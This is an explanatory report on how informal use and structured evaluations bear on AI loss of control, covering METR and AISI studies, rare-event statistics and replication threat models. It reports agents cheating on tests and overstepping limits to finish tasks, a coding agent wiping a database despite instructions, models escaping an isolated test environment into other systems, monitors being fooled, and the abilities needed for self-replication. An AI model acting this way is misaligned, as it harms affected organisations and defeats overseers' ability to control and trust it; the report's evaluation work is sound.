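# Hands-on Testing and Structured Evaluation as Evidence about Loss of Control of AI

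## What loss of control is, and what a test of a model can show

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. It has returned with frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Experts disagree sharply about how seriously to take it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research, some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before control is lost.

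The disagreement about loss of control is partly about evidence. Anyone can try a few tasks on a frontier model in a browser and form an opinion about whether such a model could escape human control. A much smaller group runs planned tests to investigate that question. What either approach can show depends on what "loss of control" means and which step towards it the test examines.

### What counts as losing control

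Official definitions of loss of control differ widely in what they cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet the EU's AI law, covers any risk from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU wording, but it falls outside the stricter definition because people regained control easily.

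*The Missing Boundary* (2026) offers a definition that a program could check. Let $s_t$ be the state of the environment at time $t$, $a_t$ the action the AI system takes, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$ the set of actions its operator has authorised, and $\Delta(s_t, a_t)$ the change that outsiders can observe. A run shows loss of control if at some time $t$

$$a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(s_t, a_t) \neq \emptyset,$$

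and no prevention mechanism interrupts the change. A model that merely writes about deleting a log file does not qualify, and neither does one whose attempt the system blocks. The appeal is that testers can read the answer off the state of the machine, with no need to trust the model's account of itself. The price is that a trivial forbidden edit counts just as a catastrophe does, while a blocked attempt, which might reveal a good deal about the model, does not count at all.

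Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, instead sort outcomes by degree. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions from governance documents, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They rate outcomes by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but that people can contain fairly easily. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. Bounded loss of control begins at about $1.4 billion of damage. This figure is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that a 2011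 US government risk assessment used to class a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

The categories are more useful than the numbers behind them. The team used the same damage estimate for both axes, so its chart cannot show a case with high severity and low persistence. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios has an estimated damage of about $30 billion, so Deviation has no example from the literature, although the wiped database would presumably belong there.

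The way control is lost is separate from how bad the result is. In *active* loss of control, an AI system evades or opposes human oversight, for instance by concealing what it does, disabling a monitor or resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss of control, people hand decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, or because they trust the results, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively or take back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control, and adds that people could also cause it deliberately by releasing highly autonomous systems.

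Tests of models deal almost entirely with active loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 studies, excludes passive loss of control. If a ministry's staff have forgotten how to do their work without an AI system, for example, examining the model will not reveal it.

### Could it, would it, and would anything stop it?

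Active loss of control happens only if a model can get past human control, acts on that ability, and the people and software around it fail to stop it. *Capability* is what a model can do when its users set it up well and it tries. *Propensity* is how a model tends to behave, regardless of its capability. *Safeguards* are the monitors, access limits and shutdown procedures meant to stop an attempt from succeeding.

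A model may have a dangerous ability and never use it, or try something forbidden and lack the skill to do it. Uuk and colleagues draw a related distinction between alignment and control. They say a model that robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend will stay controllable, but strong enough safety measures may also keep a misaligned model under control.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, put all three questions to the AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools.) METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a detective's terms for them: means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings:

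- **Capability.** Where progress was cheap to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse when a task called for strategic judgement, stealth or a grasp of what an adversary would do.
- **Propensity.** Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.
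- **Safeguards.** A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Had the monitors also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. That matters because the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and a monitor can read it.

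METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against a determined effort to shut it down. The capability findings alone would not have supported that judgement, and neither would the record of deceptive behaviour, much of which amounted to cheating at assigned work.

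A capability evaluation scores a model on tasks it would have to master before it could evade control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built one called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to replicate itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from the third quarter of 2025, when the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep their access. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in reality, or that it would spontaneously try to.

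A study of behaviour addresses propensity, meaning how often models use such abilities and why. It needs a different kind of access, to information that a score on a set of tasks does not provide. After a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, METR set out what outside investigators would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would mainly have to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also want to know whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

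A chat session bears on all three questions but does not separate them. Suppose a chatbot declines to explain how it would copy itself to another server. The cause may be a lack of knowledge, training to refuse, or a filter the company has placed around the product, and the user usually cannot tell which.

### A chat product and an agent

In an ordinary chat, a person sends a message, the model returns text, and the person decides whether to act on it. An agent may use the same model, but it adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it act over many steps.

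*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple scaffold that sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the types of action available. The model can write out its thinking before it writes its next action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold reads that text and executes the action on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. It then adds the action and the outcome to the text the model sees at the next step. A more elaborate version lets the model delegate parts of the task to new subagents, each with a clean history.

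With early models this loop soon broke down. METR tracks the change with the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports time horizons for programming tasks of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An agent may take more or less time than a human to do the same task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described long-term autonomous operation as "not yet feasible" in February 2026. METR's later evidence of agents completing weeks' worth of human software work makes that description out of date, at least for work that is easy to check.

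Agents and chatbots differ in more than how long they can work. An agent with access to a cloud computing account has the opportunity to create new computing resources or to send out a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A customer service chatbot has no such opportunity, however capable its model. But many chat products now come with tools, so a product's name is little guide to what it can do. Assessing a system requires knowing what it can reach, what it has permission to do there, and how long it works before a person checks on it.

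### One question, tested in two ways

*Informal testing* means trying a model by hand, with tasks chosen on the spot and no fixed protocol, scoring or record. In a *structured evaluation*, testers fix the tasks, settings, scoring and number of runs in advance and record them, so that others can check the result. Either method could be used, for example, to test whether a model can install an AI system on a rented server, which any self-copying system would have to do.

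An informal tester might ask a chatbot how it would do this. The chatbot replies with a sensible plan: open an account, rent a machine, download the weights, and install the software. The tester asks about a likely error message, gets a good answer, and concludes that the model could do it. Another tester words the request differently, gets a refusal, and concludes that the model could not do it, though neither tester has seen it carry out any of these steps.

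Kinniment and colleagues tested the same question in one of their 12 tasks. They instructed the agent to install GPT-J, a freely available language model, on an Amazon server in a named region and to confirm that it could generate text. They also gave staff written instructions on how to prepare the agent's machine and Amazon account, when to step in and simulate the result of an action, and what counted as complete, partially complete or not complete. The team built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and did 48 runs, which works out at one per agent per task. They set the models' temperature, which governs the randomness of the output, to zero to make runs easier to reproduce.

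Staff also edited the agents' refusals, which an ordinary user of a chat product could not do. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, a staff member replaced the sentence with one in which it agreed to make a plan, and let it continue. They did this to measure the agent's ability regardless of its inclination.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but failed when something went wrong. In the hardest kind of task, an agent had to obtain a student's university password with a fraudulent email (the student had consented, and staff intercepted the messages). The agent researched a different person with the same name and tailored the email to them, a mistake testers would not have seen if they had only discussed the plan with the model in a chat session.

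The team ran each agent only once per task, which cannot establish how often an agent would succeed. They also did not publish the agents' code, so outsiders could not repeat the runs exactly. Kinniment and colleagues warned that they had measured only four particular agents, and that better elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full capability, could produce more dangerous agents from the same models.

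### Who runs structured evaluations

That 2023 work was an early example of the practice. The team, then a project of the Alignment Research Center called ARC Evals, tested a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had provided before the public release. It examined whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself, and found it far from able to. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the first report on GPT-4 and Claude to 17 March 2023. The project became an independent nonprofit that year and took the name METR in December. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies provide access and free use of their models. It has tested some models, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without the developer's involvement.

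AISI has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 and has tested more than 30 models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. Apollo Research focuses on deception and on models that hide their capabilities. Most leading developers also test their own models and publish the results in a "system card" released with the model. Developers have the fullest access to their models, but also the most to gain from reassuring results. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that the model scored 0% over 100 trials on autonomous replication tasks, although it completed some of the substeps. On AISI's self-replication tests, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The two organisations used different tasks, so OpenAI's score cannot be compared directly with AISI's.

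## How much a personal session with a model can prove

A personal session can show that a model has some ability, but it can hardly ever show that the model lacks one. If a chatbot writes a program that works, its user learns that the model can write it. A program that fails shows only that the model did not manage it that time, with that prompt. Different wording, a tool or a second attempt might have produced a working program.

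A model's success in a personal session is useful evidence only if it is genuine. The model may say it ran a program when it did not, reproduce an answer from its training data, or get the crucial step from a hint in the user's question. Even a genuine success doesn't show how often the model would succeed, or whether it would ever attempt the task without being asked.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) shows that finding a dangerous output can be much stronger evidence than failing to find one. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Suppose testers want to know whether any prompt can get a certain dangerous output from a model, and their procedure gives a false alarm with probability $\varepsilon$. If they find the output and can reproduce it, the odds that the model is capable of it rise by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, which is 100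 for a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the output is rare and they don't find it, the odds barely change, because even a capable model would probably not have produced it during the test.

How much a failure counts depends on how likely the test was to succeed. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial draws out the behaviour if the model is risky, and $q_0$ the chance if the model is acceptable. After $n$ independent trials without the behaviour, the odds that the model is risky change by the factor

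$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Kaur illustrates this with a skilled tester who would get the behaviour out of a risky model 90% of the time and out of an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed attempt by this tester cuts the odds that the model is risky to a ninth of what they were. A fixed list of 520 prompts provides much weaker evidence if each prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on the risky model and a 1 in 2,000 chance on the acceptable one. If all 520 fail, the odds fall only to 0.77 of what they were. Someone trying a few questions in a browser has no grounds for assuming a 90% success rate on a risky model.

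### What a session samples

A session in a browser tests the released product, with its refusals and filters. The tasks are short, since a person is waiting for each answer, and a subscription buys only a modest amount of computing. Better tools, more attempts and more computing can all raise a model's performance. An agent that works unsupervised for days may get into situations that never come up in a twenty-minute conversation.

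People who test models by hand mostly use tasks from their own work. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, and found that 82% had tested a model with their own prompts, most often by giving it a task from their usual work or by reading two models' answers side by side. They judged the answers by correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with their way of working (41%). These criteria are sensible for choosing an assistant, but few people's usual work calls for the skills a model would need to evade control, such as keeping access to a machine when the owner wants to remove the model.

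The choice of prompt can also determine which model a tester prefers. Itzhak and colleagues simulated hands-on testing by having a language model rewrite programming problems to suit an imagined user. Other language models then judged which of two answers was better from that user's point of view. When the user was a beginner, the rewriting reversed the preference between GPT-5.1 and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B, changing a win rate from 3% to 77%. A control rewrite without personalization changed it only to 6%.

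Most informal testers try a prompt once or twice, although a model's answers vary from one try to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and recorded whether the model refused in most of them. A single response agreed with the majority 92.5% of the time, so a tester who tried each prompt once would have misclassified about 7.5% of the prompts. Reaching 95% agreement took at least three tries per prompt.

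In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) shared on his blog, Thane Ruthenis suspects that developers can easily make a model seem smarter by giving it a better personality. Ruthenis at first found some summaries from Deep Research, an AI research tool, dense and intelligent, but with more familiarity came to see most of them as the usual low-grade AI text.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

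Many of the behaviours that matter for loss of control would be rare, and a person's own experience is a poor instrument for detecting rare events. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction $p$ of sessions, and each session is an independent trial with the same chance. The probability of seeing nothing in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

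$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients in which no patient had a suspected side effect.

After 300 quiet sessions, which is most of a year of daily use, the upper bound is 1%. The record is still compatible with a model that misbehaves in one session out of every hundred. Lower rates are harder still to notice:

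| True rate | Chance of seeing nothing in 10 sessions | In 300 sessions | In 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 74% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.7% | 90% |

If a model misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 sessions, someone who runs 300 sessions has a 97% chance of seeing no misbehavior, while a million sessions would contain about 100 cases. A hundred rude replies may be tolerable, but even one case of an agent copying itself to an outside server could be too many.

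Sample size limits structured evaluations in the same way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. By Kaur's calculation, a perfect score on it puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the model's failure rate. To have less than a 5% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, testers would need nearly 30,000 independent prompts.

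However, a clean record is strong evidence against *common* misbehaviour. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful outputs 1% of the time with one that does so 0.5% of the time. In that comparison, 520 clean results provide 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output would. A user with hundreds of good sessions can reasonably conclude that the model does not misbehave constantly in the kind of work those sessions covered.

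Testers with more access can get further without running a million sessions. Jones and colleagues measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour. Many queries have a chance that is below 1% but above zero, including some that the model refuses almost every time. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one bad response across $n$ queries is

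$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The team converts each probability into a score, $-\log(-\log p_i)$, and fits a straight line to show how the ten highest scores grow with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of queries. The team's forecasts of the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the small set. Most of the experiments also relied on the probabilities the model assigned to particular words, which a chat window does not show.

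The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, and one person's sessions rarely are. The same user asks about similar things in similar words, so if one session shows no problem, the next probably won't either. A standard correction divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of sessions in each group of similar ones and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 sessions then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

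The rule also assumes that future conditions resemble past ones. A user who has had three hundred uneventful chats about spreadsheets cannot apply the rule to what an agent with a cloud computing account might do overnight without a separate argument linking the two situations. The company may also have replaced the model several times during the year the user had those chats.

An uneventful session also proves little if the user would not have noticed a problem. When a study reports that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Similarly, a person who never reads an agent's logs will have no problems to report, almost regardless of what the agent does.

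### Experienced users can misjudge their own results

METR tested how well people can judge AI after months of using it at work, though the question was about speed rather than danger. The study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), involved 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large, mature software projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years.

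The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks on which the developers could use AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off: economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

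The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to observe because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, and then compares the times. Screen recordings showed that when they used AI, they spent less time writing code and searching for information, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to confuse with taking less time, although the team found no clear evidence that this contributed to the slowdown.

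The trial was small, the developers reported their own working times, and they knew their code unusually well, so AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues still found a slowdown when they tried other ways of measuring and estimating the effect. But METR described the trial as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and it is now out of date as a measure of AI productivity.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The estimate for newly recruited developers was 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

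METR does not trust these figures to measure the real effect, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. The missing people and tasks are likely to be those that gain most from AI, so the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimates. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure.

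More recent evidence points to real gains. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. Code review became a bottleneck with agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving every participant the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two models. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

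The evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work has held up better than the earlier trial's 19% figure. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain was between 1.4 and 2 times on three differently worded questions about the value of their work. METR staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. This was a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the medians may not represent technical workers in general.

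None of these studies asked people how dangerous AI is. But the developers in the 2025 trial were judging something they had just experienced in their own profession, and their average estimate still got the direction of the effect wrong. People have less experience to draw on when they judge whether a model could escape control. Most users have never seen a model try, so they have had no chance to find out if they are wrong.

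### Errors towards alarm and towards dismissal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to speak as an AI imprisoned by its makers, and the chatbot replies that it wants to escape and describes a plan. The reply continues a story the user began. It shows that the model can write such a scene, which is unsurprising because its training data contains a great deal of science fiction. The user still wouldn't know whether the model would pursue such a goal without the prompt, or whether the plan would work.

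Striking transcripts also circulate without any sign of how rare they are. If a model produces something bizarre in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, a million sessions yield about 100 bizarre transcripts. If people share only those, readers don't see the other 999,900 sessions. Someone who has had 300 ordinary sessions and someone who has read the 100 transcripts could then hold opposite opinions about the same model.

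Real incidents can also mislead once they become stories. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. Furze's *Rogue AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI had relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the test and was relying on the isolation. An essay about three secret AI civilisations rising and falling inside OpenAI then drew more than half a million views in a weekend. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) takes the incidents seriously but objects to the word "rogue", arguing that it treats software as a person and obscures the issues that matter.

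A transcript is useful as evidence when readers can see the whole conversation, including any hidden instructions, and know which tools the model had, whether it took the actions it described, and how many earlier attempts there were.

People who dismiss AI progress often start from a disappointing result. In March 2025 the founder of a company that makes an automated security scanner wrote a post called *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*. Almost none of the new models the company had tried since the previous August had helped it find more bugs, even as scores on public benchmarks rose. The founder acknowledged that the company's own system might be at fault. The report was careful and drew on an internal benchmark, and it may well have been right about those models in that product. But it was a poor guide to future capabilities, since little more than a year later AI models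 were breaking into real companies' systems.

People may also stop noticing progress once a model is better than they are. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke says he would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s. Without an objective measure of chess ability, it would seem to him that the programs had stopped improving around then, although modern ones have double the rating. Similarly, a user can easily see a model improve until it reaches the user's own level in a subject, but further improvement is harder to see. Chess programs can be rated because their games have clear winners, but for many of the abilities that bear on loss of control, people have had to design tests with clear outcomes.

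### Does AI do what people tell it to do?

Everyday use seems to support a more general argument against worrying about loss of control. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, Gyges (2026) writes that AI "pretty much does what people tell it to do", because companies have successfully trained models to follow instructions. Gyges argues that when something goes wrong, the instructions were usually bad. For example, the models that hacked into important systems had been told to hack, and hacked the wrong targets. Smarter models are also better at working out what people really want. And an AI system depends on people for electricity, hardware and maintenance, and they can turn it off.

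This is largely right about ordinary use, since companies could hardly sell models that regularly ignored their customers. But the argument depends on the words "pretty much", which fit both a model that fails to follow instructions in 1 of 10,000 sessions and one that fails in 1 of 10 million. No individual user could tell the two models apart.

There is evidence against the claim that bad instructions are usually to blame. In 2025 METR examined cases in which models cheated on its tests, and concluded from the models' written reasoning that they were aware the cheating went against the user's intentions. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cheating, but misunderstanding does not explain it. The agents in METR's 2026 review still behaved this way when tasks were hard, so a user who gives a model easy tasks would seldom see it.

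The hacking incidents only partly support Gyges. OpenAI had set its models to look for weaknesses in software, so they did not take up hacking on their own. But they went beyond that task when they left the environment they were placed in, which OpenAI had meant to keep off the open internet. Gyges calls this a reasonable mistake. Even if it was, good intentions would not have kept the models under control.

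Gyges's claims about how far loss of control has progressed are better supported. Sourbut (2026) is far more worried than Gyges. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* reports that AI systems have broken into other people's computers and out of their own containment, but it describes full escape, and infiltration by an AI system acting as an insider, as hypothetical.

The point about the off switch concerns safeguards, so it does not depend on how well models behave. It holds only if someone notices in time that the switch needs pressing. Gyges accepts this, and wants people to watch AI systems as they watch airlines and power plants. Finding out whether they can do so effectively requires tests of monitoring and shutdown, which years of satisfactory chats cannot replace.

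### What hands-on use finds

Some advantages of informal testing make up for weaknesses in structured evaluation. Goedecke argues that benchmarks systematically overstate how good frontier models are. Real problems require an enormous amount of context, which is hard to build into a test. Even a good benchmark covers only a small part of the work. SWE-Bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, uses only Python. Companies also have a strong incentive to train for high scores, and Goedecke doubts that any would release a model that didn't beat its competitors on some set of tests.

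It is also unclear what some benchmark scores measure. *Giving your AI a Job Interview* cites MMLU-Pro, a popular test that includes questions about the average cranial capacity of *Homo erectus* and the title of a 1979 live album by the band Cheap Trick. Many benchmarks and their answers are also public, so they can end up in a model's training data.

METR found such a gap when it ran an AI agent on a few tasks from its 2025 developer trial. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review. In a survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of respondents said they had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested.

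Goedecke also has little faith in quickly trying a model on favourite questions. Instead, he gives it a problem he is already working on, and keeps working on the problem himself so that he understands it well enough to judge the answer. This is slow. Opinion of GPT-5 was generally very negative at its launch, and he took three months to conclude that the model was very strong at agentic work. The method suits someone choosing a tool, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because the public would already have been using the model for months by the time the tester reached a conclusion.

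For questions about loss of control, hands-on use is most valuable for finding behaviour nobody thought to test for. Benchmark designers have to decide in advance what to look for, and a large number of users will try things the designers did not foresee. Open-ended red-teamers explore more deliberately. They follow up odd answers, change their approach, and keep pushing where a model seems weak. A tester working this way might reach the high hit rates in Kaur's example of a skilled attack.

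Kaur sets two conditions for treating a failed attack as evidence of safety. First, testers need more than one independent trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial, and a second requires starting from scratch, preferably with a different person. Second, testers need to know how often their approach works on a model known to have the ability. If it rarely works there, its failure on a new model is weak evidence of safety. An approach that succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe models is also no use, even if its success rate is high.

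A surprising discovery can be worth following up even if it doesn't meet those conditions. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and finds that it has also switched off the program that logs its actions. The user should save the full conversation, the model's name and version, its settings and the tools it could use, then try the same request in a fresh session. If the agent does it again, the user should change one thing at a time, such as using a different folder, using a logging program that doesn't interfere with the job, or explicitly telling the agent to leave the program running. These tests are the start of a structured evaluation, which also needs a rule for what counts as switching off the log and enough runs to estimate how often it happens.

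## Turning the worry about loss of control into tasks that can be scored

Someone who catches an agent switching off its log starts from odd behaviour and works towards a test. People who evaluate models for loss of control mostly start at the other end, with a harm that has not happened yet, and ask what a model would need to be able to do to cause it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe the usual procedure in *Declare and Justify*, a paper that is mainly a critique of it. Evaluators go through five steps:

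1. Write a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about.
2. List the abilities a model would need in order to carry out those steps.
3. Find *precursors*, which are earlier and weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones.
4. Build *proxy tasks*, safe stand-ins for those abilities that testers can score.
5. Decide in advance which result will change a decision, such as whether to release the model.

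Testers use precursor abilities to anticipate what future models might be able to do. For a model that already exists, they can skip the precursors and build proxy tasks for the dangerous ability itself.

Suppose a company worries that an agent might keep a copy of itself running after its operator shuts it down. The agent would need a machine the operator doesn't control, a working copy on that machine, and lasting access to it. Installing a model on a machine that the testers supply is easier, so agents should be able to do it earlier, and a program can check whether the installed model answers a question. The company might decide that an agent that succeeds in three of ten runs gets no cloud computing account until the company has tested its monitors.

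The company should pick the passing threshold before the runs, because a team that wants to release a model can usually find a reason to accept the score it got. The company also has to decide what a low score would permit, because ten failures in ten runs are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 26% ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$).

### What METR's three threat models demand

METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 covered three threats: AI that greatly speeds up AI research, AI that copies itself and runs beyond human control, and AI that sabotages the laboratory using it. METR explained what these threats would require in a November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

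For AI research, METR sets the threshold at making researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI. That requires nearly complete automation of engineering work. If people still have to spend a fraction $h$ of the original working time on a project, the speed-up cannot exceed $1/h$, even if the AI system's share takes no time. METR estimates that reading, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A team that checks everything therefore stays below a factor of ten in those areas, and only a model that needs hardly any checking could help it exceed that.

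It is hard to measure how close a company has come to that bar. In a March 2026 poll reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, 130 research employees gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had already objected to Anthropic's use of a similar staff survey, finding that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people answer such questions so inaccurately.

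*Rogue replication* means that AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and evade shutdown. The hard part is doing this while hiding from police and companies' fraud teams, so METR expects a replicating agent to need far more reliability than a programming test requires. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

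A saboteur needs less independence than a replicator but more stealth, because it has to do damage during its assigned work without anyone noticing. The damage it could do depends heavily on what the laboratory gives it access to. METR therefore asked OpenAI about access as well as testing the model, and OpenAI said it did not rely on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

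By November METR had dropped general sabotage from its assessment, although it still considered whether a model might tamper with the evidence about itself. METR had found it increasingly hard to say which kinds of sabotage to include, and thought that a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer. This difficulty arose at the first step of the procedure, because testers have to say what the harm is before they can break it down into abilities.

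### RepliBench, from threat to task

Replication is easier to break down. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, uses a modified form of fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with a failure and work backwards to everything that would have to happen first. AISI concluded that a model would need four abilities to replicate across the internet:

- **Obtaining weights:** getting a copy of its own weights out of the place where its developer keeps them.
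- **Replicating onto compute:** installing a working copy of itself on new machines.
- **Obtaining resources:** getting the money or computing power to run the copies.
- **Persistence:** keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

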